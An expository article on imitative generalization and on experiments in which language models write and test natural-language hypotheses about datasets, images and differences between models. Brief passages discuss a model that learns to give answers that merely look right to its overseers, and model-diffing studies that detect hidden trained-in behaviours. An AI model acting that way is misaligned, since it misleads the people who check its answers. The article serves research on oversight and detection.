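# Language models that propose and test hypotheses in words, as evidence on imitative generalization

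## What does imitative generalization ask for, and what would an experiment on it look like?

Imitative generalization is a proposal from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. When a machine-learning system has learned from one kind of data and must handle another, it ordinarily applies what it learned in whatever way its training happened to produce. Under imitative generalization, developers instead search for a text that people find plausible and that helps them predict the known data. People then use that text to judge the new data. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2020 under the name "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at the AI company OpenAI, wrote a simpler account and gave the idea its present name.

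Other researchers have built systems in which a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) writes hypotheses about a dataset in plain words, and a person, a second model or a computer program tests them. Most of these researchers had other aims, such as finding out what is in a large collection of text. But their systems carry out parts of what Christiano and Barnes proposed, so their results are evidence on whether the proposal could work.

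### Two rules for the same photographs

Supervised learning trains a network on labelled data. This training data, D, pairs each input x, such as a photograph, with a label y, such as the name of a dog breed. The goal is to predict the labels for D*, a second set of inputs that has no labels yet. If D* comes from the same source as D, a network that predicts well on held-back examples of D will do about as well on D*. That isn't guaranteed under a distribution shift, where D* comes from a different source.

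*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical task in which people label photographs of dogs by breed. The labellers know dogs in general but can't tell all the breeds apart and have no identification guide. They have D, a set of photographs labelled with the correct breeds. Every husky in D happens to be standing on snow, but some of the huskies in D* are standing on grass.

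Two rules now account for D equally well. One is that a husky is a big fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other is that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half has many white pixels. More photographs from the same source wouldn't help us tell which rule is right, because those huskies would be standing on snow too. The rules give different answers on D*. A network that has learned the pixel rule will miss the husky on the lawn, and may well label a terrier in the snow a husky. A feature like the snow, which predicts the label in D but isn't what the label means, is called a shortcut.

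Someone who has never heard of huskies would still guess that the name refers to the wolf-like dog, because people expect a breed's name to depend on the animal and not on the ground under it. Such an expectation, held before checking how well either rule fits, is a prior. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an exposition of Christiano's idea by a participant in the research training programme SERI MATS, equates a network's prior with its inductive biases, meaning whatever in its architecture and training makes it likelier to fit some functions than others. Barnes thinks these biases probably make a network no likelier to learn the rule about the wolf-like dog than the one about white pixels.

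The dog-breed example stands in for the case that worries Christiano and Barnes, in which a model knows more about the world than its overseers do. Developers can train such a model only on questions whose answers people can check. On those questions, a policy of answering truthfully does no better than a policy of giving whatever answer will look right to the people checking. The two policies give different answers on the questions people can't check, which are the ones that matter most. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano argues that the second policy may be much simpler for a network to learn, because it uses only information that people can verify. If he is right, the network's own prior favors the second policy, which corresponds to relying on the snow in the dog-breed example.

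### What the search maximizes

Christiano introduces the proposal with cases that existing methods can handle. Suppose D contains forecasting questions from past years with their outcomes, and D* contains questions about the years ahead. If both are small, a person can study D and then forecast D*. If D* is large, the person can forecast a random sample of it, and a network can learn to imitate those forecasts and fill in the rest. The person does the generalizing from past to future, so the network only handles questions from the same pool as its training questions, where networks are reliable on average.

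This stops working when D is large, because nobody can read and learn from a billion examples. The proposal is to condense D into a text, z, that a person can absorb.

Christiano imagined z as a few pages of background: models for extrapolating trends, some assumptions, estimates of important quantities. For the dogs it would be a list of breed descriptions. Two quantities decide how good a given z is. Its prior, written Prior(z), is how probable people judge the text to be on its face, before they know how well it fits. Its likelihood is the probability that the labels in D have if the text is true. For a single example this is P(y | x, z), the probability that a person would give to label y for input x while taking everything in z for granted. The best text, z*, is the one that maximizes

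log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all the pairs (x, y) in D.

The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The probability of z after seeing D is proportional to Prior(z) times the probability of D's labels given z. If the examples are independent once z is fixed, the second factor is a product with one term per example, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives this and points out that the result is the single most probable text (the maximum a posteriori estimate), whereas Christiano had said he wanted z to express a spread of beliefs, for example that some quantity lies anywhere between 2 and 3. The exposition uses the single best text because it is hard to get anything else out of the concrete descriptions.

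Splitting the problem this way makes it manageable for people. Each person judges only how plausible one text is, or judges one photograph given one text. A computer adds up the judgments, so no person has to weigh all of D.

### The procedure

Barnes gives the training procedure in an appendix. In outline it has five parts, of which the first three run at the same time.

1. Search over texts for the z with the highest total score. People can't score every candidate by hand, so the search relies on networks that predict their judgments.
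2. Learn people's judgments of plausibility. Asking someone for the absolute probability of a text is unreasonable, so people see two texts and pick the likelier, and a network learns to give each text a score that agrees with their picks.
3. Learn people's judgments of labels. People see an input and a text, and judge how probable a label is if the text is true. Another network learns to predict what they will answer. As the search moves on to new sorts of text, people judge some of those as well and both networks retrain, so that neither has to score texts unlike the ones it learned from.
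4. Give people z* and have them label a random sample of D*. A labeller would see the husky on grass next to the descriptions of all the breeds, and say how likely it is that this is a husky.
5. Train a final network on those labels, and run it on the remainder of D*.

The model of P(y | x, z) imitates people and is never trained to fit D. An experimenter could easily get this wrong. If the model did learn from the labels in D, it would soon learn that white ground goes with "husky", and it would then give the right labels a high probability whatever z contained. The score would stop depending on z, and the shortcut would be back inside a network, where nobody can read it. If the model instead predicts only what a person would answer given the photograph and z, a regularity in D can raise the score only by being written into z, where people can see it and object.

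This also distinguishes imitative generalization from a similar but simpler scheme, which trains a network to make predictions and explain them, and penalizes explanations that look suspicious. In that scheme, nothing ties the explanation to the computation that produced the prediction, so a network could base its prediction on the snow but give an explanation based on fluffy coats. Imitative generalization scores a text by how well its users predict with only the text and their own general knowledge.

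Even if every part works, imitative generalization assures only average quality on D*. The final network can still fail on inputs too rare to appear in the labelled sample, and it will be fooled by deliberately altered images much as an ordinary classifier would.

### How far a prior can hold off a shortcut

Some invented numbers illustrate how the two terms trade off. Natural-log probabilities are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Suppose people find the wolf-like-dog text 15 nats more plausible than the white-pixels text, a factor of about 3.3 million. If the two texts give the labels in D the same probability, the wolf-like-dog text scores 15 nats higher overall, and the husky on the lawn is labeled correctly.

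Now suppose the white-pixels text fits slightly better, by 0.01 nats per example, which is the difference between giving the right label a probability of 0.900 and giving it 0.909. Such an edge could arise because counting white pixels leaves little room for doubt, while a description like "looks much like a wolf" will make a careful labeller hesitate over a malamute. The prior counts only once, but the edge adds up with every example, so the two texts tie at 1,500 examples. Beyond that the shortcut scores higher, and at 10,000 examples it leads by 85 nats.

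In a large dataset, then, a shortcut that fits slightly better will beat a mediocre description, even if people find the description more plausible. A better description might beat the shortcut, if someone or something can find it. Suppose the search turns up a longer text that also explains how to tell a husky from a malamute, and that this text fits D as well as the pixel rule does. If its extra claims make it 5 nats less plausible, it still scores 10 nats higher than the pixel rule, however large D grows.

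Mistakes in the learned judgments add up in the same way. If the model of P(y | x, z) overstates how well people do with the pixel rule by 0.01 nats per example, the damage is the same as from a real edge of that size. And 15 nats may be more than anyone can measure. A common way of turning comparisons into scores sets the gap between two texts equal to the log odds that people prefer one to the other. If labellers pick the wrong text by accident one time in a hundred, a direct comparison of these two yields a gap of about 4.6 nats, however sure the labellers really are. The shortcut would then need only some 460 examples to get ahead. (Comparisons with texts of middling plausibility could stretch the scale, at the cost of more labelling.)

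### Whether a text can do the job

Barnes calls imitative generalization more a research proposal than an algorithm, and most of her doubts are about z. Text offers no gradient, the signal a training algorithm uses to adjust a network's weights. She suggests having people write hypotheses and then training a model to imitate how they explore. A language model that proposes hypotheses is a rough version of this, and it needs no special training because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

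Her larger doubt is whether the knowledge can be put into words at all. People learn to recognize breeds far more easily from examples than from descriptions. Even so, dogs are an easy case, because human vision fills in whatever the text leaves out. In Barnes's example of a blind labeller, z would have to explain how to go through an image pixel by pixel and compute its edges. Every labeller might be in that position for a subject such as protein folding. One possible solution is to let z be a neural network with written annotations on its parts ("this neuron responds to dog ears"). But someone could then annotate the snow detector as the husky detector, which fits D just as well. People would have to notice that ears, tail and coat contribute nothing to it, and rate the annotation as implausible.

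Christiano moved in this direction too. In a comment that *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes, written about a year after his original post, he said that z would have to reflect something like the structure of the ordinary network that developers would otherwise have trained on D. A z that large is a problem for the prior in particular, because a person judging how plausible the whole text is has to consider all of it, including how its claims bear on each other, while a person labeling one photograph may need only the page about huskies. Christiano hoped that AI assistants could help people judge the text by breaking it into pieces or debating what follows from it, but those methods have open problems of their own.

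The final network may also be uncompetitive, because it imitates people who have read a guide, and such people may do worse than someone with years of practice on D or a network that simply fits D. Developers who have to choose between a safe system and a more accurate one may well choose the more accurate one. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said on the podcast AXRP that she didn't think they had "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work", though the direction seemed right to her.

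### From the proposal to experiments

Christiano himself linked imitative generalization to experimental work in a comment on a blog post. The post, *Early 2022 Paper Round-up* (jsteinhardt, 2022), presented recent papers by students and collaborators, including one by Ruiqi Zhong, Charlie Snell and colleagues, whose system uses a language model to describe how two collections of text differ. Christiano wrote the next day, 15 April 2022, that the paper's motivation and approach overlapped a good deal with imitative generalization. As far as he knew, his own writing had not led anyone to do the work, and he described the purpose of that writing as thinking through the limits of such techniques well in advance.

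Zhong and colleagues had in mind uses where people want the description for its own sake, but Christiano wrote in the same comment that he cared more, in the long run, about classifiers that generalize safely to unlabeled data, which is the D* half of the proposal. He doubted that verbal hypotheses could cover even most of what models learn, but thought they were the best thing to try first. He hoped developers would someday see what percentage of a classifier's performance a verbal hypothesis accounts for.

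Four years later, there was still little experimental work on the proposal. On 6 June 2026, a reader commented on a post about prompt optimization, a technique that improves a model's results by rewriting its instructions while leaving its weights unchanged. The reader saw big similarities to imitative generalization, called the proposal theoretically promising but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it. One reader's comment is weak evidence that no such work exists, but no published experiment seems to have run the whole procedure, with people's judgments of plausibility guiding the search and people labeling D* at the end.

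What researchers have done is test parts of it, often without meaning to. Five questions help to place any such experiment.

1. Who proposes z? The proposal leaves this open, and a language model is a fair choice. But a language model brings a prior of its own. Asked about huskies, it could write "wolf-like dog" without a glance at D, so invented breeds with unfamiliar markings would make a better test than real ones.
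2. Who judges its plausibility? In the proposal people do, without regard to fit, and their verdict enters the score. An experiment that ranks hypotheses by fit alone gives every text the same prior, and a tie between the dog and the snow stays a tie. A language model can rate plausibility in people's place, but then someone has to check that its ratings agree with theirs.
3. Who applies it? The executor (whoever or whatever labels inputs on the assumption that z is true) may be a person, a model or a program. A model that already knows what huskies look like can label them correctly with a useless text in front of it. Running the same executor with no text, or with a wrong one, shows how much of the work z is doing.
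4. Does D* differ from D? Accuracy on held-back examples from the same source is evidence that z fits. It is no evidence about distribution shift, because the pixel rule would pass that test as well. The data have to change in a way that breaks some shortcut which works on D.
5. Does anyone know the truth on D*? In the situation that the proposal is for, nobody does. An experimenter needs the answers all the same, and has to keep them from everyone who writes, rates or applies the text.

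A full experiment on the husky problem would use photographs of many breeds that the labellers don't know, with some breeds always on snow in D and often on grass in D*. The breeds would have to be numerous enough, and similar enough, that the labellers couldn't just look through D and make their own notes; Barnes points out that the scheme has no purpose where they can. A language model would propose guides, and people's comparisons and labels would set the two terms of the score. Other people, who had never seen D, would label a sample of D* with the winning guide, and a final network would learn from their labels. The experimenters would also train a second network directly on D, and have a further group label D* with a guide that the search had picked for fit alone. If the network trained on people's labels for D* did better on huskies on grass than the one trained on D, that would be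 evidence for the proposal as a whole. If labellers with the winning guide did better than labellers with the best-fitting one, that would be evidence for the human prior in particular.

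## How does a language model describe the difference between two sets of data?

The system that Christiano commented on in 2022 carries out two steps of such an experiment. One language model writes hypotheses, and a second estimates how well each one fits. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) presents the system, which is built to find what is true more often of the texts in one set than of those in another. Any labelled dataset with two classes provides two such sets. If one holds spam and the other holds ordinary messages, a sentence that describes the difference is a hypothesis about what the label "spam" means, and so a very short z.

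### From two sets of texts to five hypotheses

The proposer was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so a prompt had room for five texts from each set. Two sets often overlap, and five random texts from each may not show the difference. Zhong and colleagues therefore first trained a classifier to tell the sets apart and ranked the texts by its confidence in classifying them. They drew examples from the top 5 percent, from the top 20 percent and from the whole set. They made ten prompts from each of these three pools and had GPT-3 complete each prompt twice, which yielded 60 hypotheses.

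Each prompt lists the ten texts and then starts a sentence, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which GPT-3 completes. Without restrictions, GPT-3 tended to write endings like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". That ending makes two claims, and the second is about a whole group, so nobody can check it on a single text. To prevent this, the researchers blocked words like "group" and cut the sentence off at the first comma or full stop.

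How the examples are chosen could matter for imitative generalization. A classifier is most confident where the feature it relies on is strongest, and that feature may be a shortcut. If the classifier had learned to identify huskies by the snow around them, the proposer would mostly see huskies surrounded by a lot of snow.

Ten texts are too few to tell whether a hypothesis holds in general, so a second model, the verifier, tests it on a larger sample. This is the executor's job. Zhong and colleagues define the meaning of a hypothesis by what people would say: "is more positive" holds for a pair of texts if most crowdworkers judge the first to be more positive than the second. Paying crowdworkers to judge every pair would cost too much, so the verifier, a question-answering model called UnifiedQA with 11 billion parameters, predicts their answers. It considers each pair twice, once with the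 text a from set A in first place and once with the text b from set B in first place. With V = 1 for "yes" and V = 0 for "no", the pair's score is

½ × (V(z, a, b) − V(z, b, a) + 1)

A pair scores 1 if the verifier picks out the text from A both times, 0 if it picks out the text from B both times, and ½ if it gives the same yes-or-no answer in both orders. A verifier that always says "yes" therefore scores ½, no better than chance. The score of z is the average over 400 random pairs. It estimates how often someone who knew only z could tell which text came from A. The system prints the five hypotheses with the highest scores.

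To improve both models, the researchers put together 302 hypotheses, such as "loves school" and "is written in first person". GPT-3 wrote texts to satisfy each one, and crowdworkers removed those that didn't. The researchers then trained the proposer to recover a hypothesis from five texts that satisfied it and five that didn't, and the verifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. The verifier thus learned from people's judgments about other hypotheses and never from the labels of the dataset under study, as imitative generalization requires of its model of P(y | x, z).

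### The score on an invented example

Suppose A holds ten spam messages, B holds ten ordinary ones, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The hypothesis "Asks for money or personal details" is true of eight messages in A and one in B. Pairing each message in A with each message in B gives 100 pairs. A pair scores 1 if only the spam message fits the hypothesis (8 × 9 = 72 pairs), 0 if only the ordinary message fits (2 × 1 = 2 pairs), and ½ if both fit or neither does (the other 26 pairs). The average score is (72 + 13) / 100 = 0.85.

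Suppose "contains a link" is true of nine messages in A and one in B. By the same arithmetic it scores (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, so it ranks higher. People would say that asking for money is closer to what makes a message spam, but the calculation doesn't use their opinion.

### How often the descriptions matched people's

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 classification tasks for which people had already described the positive class in words. They compared the system's top five descriptions for each task with the human ones, and counted a success if the best of the five had the same or nearly the same meaning. They did not know which version of the system had produced the descriptions they were judging.

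| Version of the system | Successes out of 54 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned 13-billion-parameter proposer, no verifier | 4 | 7% |
| Untuned 13-billion-parameter proposer, with verifier | 17 | 31% |
| Tuned 13-billion-parameter proposer, with verifier | 33 | 61% |
| Tuned 175-billion-parameter proposer, with verifier | 41 | 76% |

Using a verifier to check the guesses on more data raised the small untuned proposer's success rate from 7% to 31%, and training the proposer raised it further to 61%. The researchers didn't systematically test whether a tuned proposer still needs the verifier. To test whether the tuned proposer was merely repeating hypotheses from its training, they tried a version that could only choose among the 302 training hypotheses, and it succeeded on 10 tasks, or 19%. The best system's success rate falls from 76% to 59% if only its first choice counts.

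### Shortcuts that the descriptions exposed

One of the 13 tasks that the best system failed was built on SUBJ, a dataset researchers had used to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The human description of the subjective class was "contains subjective opinions". The system described the subjective class as "is a quote from a film review" and the objective class as "is a plot summary of a film". The benchmark counted this as unrelated to the human description. But Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that the subjective sentences came from film reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries, so the system had described D more accurately than the human description did. Its description would still be a bad guide for labelling opinions in newspaper articles, if those were D*.

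A second case was MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence may follow from the first or contradict it. The system received only the second sentences, and described those from the contradicting pairs with phrases like "contains a negative statement". Other researchers had found years earlier that some models use this pattern as a shortcut, predicting a contradiction whenever the second sentence contains "not" or "never", regardless of the first sentence.

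For a collection of spam text messages, the system reported that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". The researchers then gave ten of their own messages about research, all containing links, to a classifier that was 99% accurate on data from the same source. It labelled all ten as spam, but none after the researchers removed the links. The test was small, but it shows that the classifier relied on links, which the description alone could not have established.

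In all three cases a person had to read the description and decide whether it named a shortcut. Zhong and colleagues leave that decision to the user.

### Adding the user's goal

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also gives the proposer a sentence or two on what the user wants to know. Suppose a user compares highly graded essays with poorly graded ones to learn about writing style. The hypothesis "achieves higher scores" separates the sets perfectly but is useless, and "argues for abortion" has nothing to do with style. With the goal in its prompt, the proposer can concentrate on hypotheses like "writes in first person".

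They also simplified the score. Each hypothesis h is now a statement about a single text, and T(h, x) is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that it is true of text x. Validity is the difference between the averages for the two sets:

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over A − average of T(h, x) over B

In the spam example, "contains a link" has a validity (V) of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and "asks for money or personal details" has a validity of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. When every judgment is yes or no, validity is the 2022 score on a different scale, since the 2022 score equals (1 + V) / 2.

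To test whether stating the goal helps, the researchers built 300 artificial problems in which two sets of texts differ in two ways. The texts in A might all be in English and mostly about sports, and those in B all in French and mostly about art, while the user asks about topic. The difference in language is a shortcut, since it separates the sets perfectly but isn't what the user wants. With GPT-4 as proposer, the system gave the right answer on 27% of the problems when it had both the goal and the verifier, 15% without the goal, 8% without the verifier, and 5% with neither. Stating the goal helped, but even the best version failed on most problems. One likely reason is that the goal affects only what the proposer writes. If the proposer lists even one hypothesis about language, that hypothesis will usually rank first because its validity is nearly 1.

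The second collection has 675 real problems, from airline reviews to political speeches, and nobody knows the right answers to them. For 100 of these problems, three of the researchers rated hypotheses from 0 to 2 without knowing which ones came from a proposer that had seen the goal. Hypotheses written with the goal averaged 1.68 for relevance and 1.24 for novelty, compared with 1.20 and 0.97 for those written without it. The raters agreed only moderately, and least on novelty, but each favored the hypotheses written with the goal.

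The system produced 3,296 findings on the real problems. Checking them all with crowdworkers would have been too expensive, so the researchers picked 21 that looked promising, and 13 passed a statistical test on texts the system hadn't seen. For instance, reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of Air Canada itself. The verifier rated the validity of that finding at 0.38, and crowdworkers rated it at 0.16. The verifier's estimate was higher than the crowdworkers' for all 13 findings. Part of the gap is probably due to selection, because the system scored its hypotheses on the same half of the data it had used to find them. Part may be due to real disagreement between the verifier and people. In imitative generalization, such disagreement would add up over every example in D.

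People's judgments can also be wrong. Crowdworkers judged that women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's do. Zhong and colleagues warn that crowdworkers who associate women with family may see mentions of family that aren't there, and that even a real difference wouldn't show what caused it.

### From texts to images

In 2024 Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, applied the design to photographs. Their system, VisDiff, has one model write captions for 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes differences from the captions. CLIP, a model that measures how closely an image matches a piece of text, then ranks the proposals over all the images. On the hardest 50 of 187 test pairs, such as people practicing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, the first choice was right 61% of the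 time, and the right answer was among the first five 80% of the time. (Partial matches count half.)

VisDiff can also describe a distribution shift. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, and in 2019 researchers made a second version by nearly the same procedure, but models trained on the original lose 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new version. VisDiff's top description of the new photographs was "photos taken from Instagram". Some of them date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing fast, and Dunlap and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the loss. They didn't test this directly, but they did test a related description, that two classifiers make more mistakes on images of people interacting with objects. They used a separate program to find people and measured each classifier's accuracy on images with and without them. One classifier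 scored 67.2% with people and 70.0% without, and the other scored 68.8% and 72.3%. The description was correct, but it accounts for only a small part of the classifiers' errors.

Later work has mostly replaced the models in this design. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) gives the proposer a structured description of each whole set instead of captions for single images, which improved the results in five of six comparisons. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested VisDiff on 57 pairs of chest X-ray collections with differences that radiologists had approved. VisDiff's first choice was right 2% of the time, compared with 47% for RadDiff's own version.

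Shen and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time, so their results show which parts caused the errors. With general-purpose models, the list of candidates included the correct difference for 29% of the pairs. Captions from a model trained on chest X-rays raised that to 78%, but the correct difference still came first for only 10%. When they also replaced CLIP with a version trained on X-rays, the list was no better, but the correct difference came first for 29%. So medical knowledge helped the system both to propose the right hypothesis and to recognise it. Most of the remaining gain came from feeding the best candidates back to the proposer for another round.

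The same system found what look like shortcuts in medical AI. Classifiers can identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which had puzzled researchers. According to Shen and colleagues, the differences their system found relate to how the images were taken rather than to anatomy.

### What the score omits

In an appendix to the 2022 paper, Zhong and colleagues apply Bayes' rule as Christiano's formula for imitative generalization does, but with a uniform prior, which makes every hypothesis equally plausible at the outset. The ranking then depends only on how well each hypothesis fits the data, so a shortcut ranks first if it fits best.

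People's sense of what is plausible can still influence which hypotheses the proposer writes, because GPT-3 learned from human writing and people chose the 302 hypotheses used in its extra training. This makes odd hypotheses rarer, but a hypothesis that reaches the list isn't penalized for being odd. For questions that ask about an entity, the closest match to the human description among the best system's top five hypotheses was "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'", which few people would find a plausible account of what the questions had in common.

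Adding a plausibility rating to the 2022 score would not be enough to restore the prior. Christiano's measure of fit is a sum over all the examples, whereas the 2022 score is an average and stays between 0 and 1 however large the dataset is. Someone would therefore have to choose how much weight to give the rating, and Bayes' rule would not determine that weight.

The ratings in the goal-driven work don't provide a prior either. Zhong and colleagues told raters to assume that a hypothesis was true and judge how much it would matter. Their example is the claim that something can travel faster than light, which would be a very meaningful discovery but is highly implausible. The novelty rating is nearly the opposite of a prior, because it is lowest for hypotheses that people would have been nearly certain of before seeing the data.

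In his comment on the 2022 system, Christiano pointed out another limitation. He thought that "summarizing differences between distributions" claimed too much, because the system finds a hypothesis that is good for telling which set a text came from, and that hypothesis need not capture all or even most of the differences. The 2023 findings support his point. For eight of the 13, the paper reports how well people's ratings on the hypothesis separate the two sets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The values run from 0.53 to 0.73. These differences are real, but a labeller relying on only one of them would make many mistakes. Some later researchers use an even weaker standard. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts a difference as valid if the property is more than one percentage point more common in one set.

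One remedy is to use several hypotheses together. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) uses a language model to judge whether each statement, such as "asks about COVID symptoms", is true of each text, then fits a statistical model to the yes-or-no answers. A classifier built this way can use many statements, and people can read them all. It is closer to the long guide that Christiano and Barnes had in mind than a single sentence is.

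### Comparing two language models

By 2026 researchers were using the same design to find differences in how two language models behave, such as one model before and after further training. They give both models the same prompts, and the two sets of answers take the place of A and B. This is a good test of the system because researchers can plant a difference and see whether the system finds it.

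In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of a model to adopt a persona and compared it with an uninstructed copy. They sorted the prompts by subject and had a language model write one hypothesis per subject from about 20 pairs of answers. Another model then scored answers to new prompts without being told which copy had written them. A correction for multiple testing limited how many hypotheses could pass by chance. They tested 36 personas with four runs each, and every run produced at least one hypothesis that named the persona.

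But almost every hypothesis passed the test, and on average only 65% of the subjects produced one that named the persona. The other hypotheses mostly described related but vaguer traits. They still scored 0.90 at separating the two copies, on the scale from 0.5 to 1, compared with 0.96 for those that named the persona. A hypothesis can therefore predict new examples very well and still miss what the researchers changed. Pope and colleagues had also made the task easier by picking personas that show up clearly in writing.

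*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of a subtler difference, using a model that other researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither of the two methods compared found this assumption, though both found real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. When they investigated, Kempf and colleagues found that few of their prompts gave the assumption any chance to show, and that it rarely showed even then, so a correct hypothesis about it would have had little in the data to support it.

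They also split the usual score in two. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behavior appears more strongly in one model's answer than in the other's, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which that model is the one named in the hypothesis. The hypothesis that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice more often than the original had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. A single score based on the difference in frequency would be 0.034 for this hypothesis, and also for one that applied to every prompt but named the right model only 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. The first hypothesis is far more useful to anyone worried about rare but serious failures.

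### Searching for shortcuts on purpose

Most of these systems find shortcuts by accident, because a shortcut is one of the things that can separate two sets. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for them directly. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that keep appearing but aren't logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, it also writes a short program that checks whether a text contains it. This removes a weakness of the 2022 system, whose verifier couldn't detect links as reliably as a simple rule can. Another model then writes altered versions of the texts so that the researchers can test whether a classifier depends on the pattern. Zhong and colleagues did a similar test by hand when they removed the links from ten messages.

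Deciding that a pattern isn't necessary for a task is a judgment of plausibility, which the earlier scores don't include. In *UNMASK*, the language model makes that judgment when it proposes the pattern, so if it mistakes a shortcut for part of what the label means, it won't list the shortcut.

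## How do language models find the rule behind a few examples?

A description like "asks for money more often" is true only on average, so it doesn't settle how to classify many individual messages. Other researchers have asked for something stricter by showing a language model a few inputs with their outputs and asking for the rule that turns each input into its output. Anyone can then apply the rule to a new input, as a labeller would apply z to D*, and compare the result with the right answer.

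### Stating the task behind five examples

In *Instruction Induction*, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) asked language models to infer an instruction from five examples. They used 24 simple language tasks, such as forming plurals, finding antonyms and making sentences more formal. The prompt described someone giving a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend writing an output for each. It then listed the five pairs and ended with "The instruction was", leaving the model to complete the sentence. The researchers gave the model's instruction, without the examples, to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and measured how well InstructGPT did on 100 new inputs.

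Instructions written by InstructGPT itself averaged 43.6 out of 100 on this measure, and those written by people averaged 66.4. The original GPT-3 averaged only 6.5, mostly because it rarely wrote an instruction at all.

Imitative generalization requires hiding the examples from the executor, so that the text has to contain whatever the examples taught. But the executor can also draw on knowledge that isn't in the text. InstructGPT's most common instruction for plurals was "Add 's' to the end of each word", which is wrong for many nouns. The executor often wrote the correct plural anyway, such as "lives" for "life". When the task was to put sentences into the passive, GPT-3 often wrote only "The friend wrote the following output:", which contains no instruction. The executor frequently responded by rephrasing the sentence in the passive, and GPT-3's texts scored higher on that task than InstructGPT's,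 nearly all of which said to swap the subject and the object.

The opposite error occurred with antonyms, where 60% of InstructGPT's instructions were "Reverse the input". A person might guess that this refers to the word's meaning, but the executor reversed its letters. So an instruction's score depends on the executor as well as the wording, and an instruction that works for a model may not work for people.

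A few examples can also fit more than one rule. If "The coffee is too hot" becomes "The, too, hot", the rule could be either to keep words containing a T or to keep words with three letters. (Psychologists study this kind of ambiguity with the number game, in which people see a few numbers and judge which others fit the same rule.) According to Honovich and colleagues, five examples were usually enough to remove the ambiguity in their tasks.

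### From words to programs

Harder puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use ideas like symmetry, counting and gravity, so they require little specialist knowledge.

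In *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses in words for each puzzle. Because testing all of them would have been expensive, either GPT-4 condensed them into eight or a person picked out a correct one, if there was one. GPT-4 then translated each remaining hypothesis into eight Python programs, and the system ran them on the puzzle's examples. If no program reproduced every example, the system gave GPT-4 the errors and GPT-4 revised the programs, up to three times. The best-fitting program produced the answer for the new grid.

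One puzzle shows a black grid, eight cells by eight, with a single colored shape on it. The hypothesis the person selected was to cut out the shape and place a second copy beside it. GPT-4's program solved the puzzle by finding every cell that isn't black, taking the smallest rectangle that contains them all, and putting two copies of it side by side. For example, if the shape spans rows 2 to 4 and columns 5 to 7, the program cuts out a three-by-three block and returns a grid three cells high and six wide.

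However, the selected hypothesis contains a mistake. It describes the shape as a two-by-two square with a corner missing, but gives the output size as three by six, when two such squares side by side would measure two by four. The program measures the shape instead of relying on the stated size, so it was still correct. The condensed hypothesis for the same puzzle was to "expand or duplicate" the shapes "according to the specified pattern". It specified no pattern, but it also led to a correct program.

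GPT-4 could write a working program from an incomplete hypothesis because it saw the examples again when it wrote the program, and could get from them whatever the hypothesis left out. A person who had only the condensed hypothesis couldn't have solved the puzzle, so a working program is weak evidence that the hypothesis was good.

Wang and colleagues tested the variants on 100 puzzles, chosen at random from the 400 in ARC's training set.

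| How GPT-4 solved the puzzle | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Wrote the output grid directly | 17 |
| Used a hypothesis in words, then wrote the output grid | 19 |
| Wrote 64 programs without a hypothesis in words | 23 |
| Wrote programs from eight condensed hypotheses | 30 |
| Wrote programs from a hypothesis that a person selected | 33 |
| Wrote programs from descriptions that people had written | 45 |

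Human selection solved only three more puzzles than the automatic version, a difference that could easily be chance, though it needed eight programs per puzzle rather than 64. The person couldn't help with 51 of the puzzles, because GPT-4 hadn't written a correct hypothesis for them. Of the other 49, 33 led to a correct program. The person had to recognise a correct rule, which is different from judging how plausible a rule is before knowing whether it fits. The 33% is therefore an estimate of what a near-perfect filter would achieve rather than a measure of the value of a human prior.

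Wang and colleagues call the 33% "on par" with the result for human-written descriptions, but their table gives 45% for those. The descriptions came from a collection of ARC instructions that people had written for other people to follow, but GPT-4 turned fewer than half of them into working programs. In one case it misunderstood a person's phrase "color pattern" but succeeded with its own wording, "3x3 colored square".

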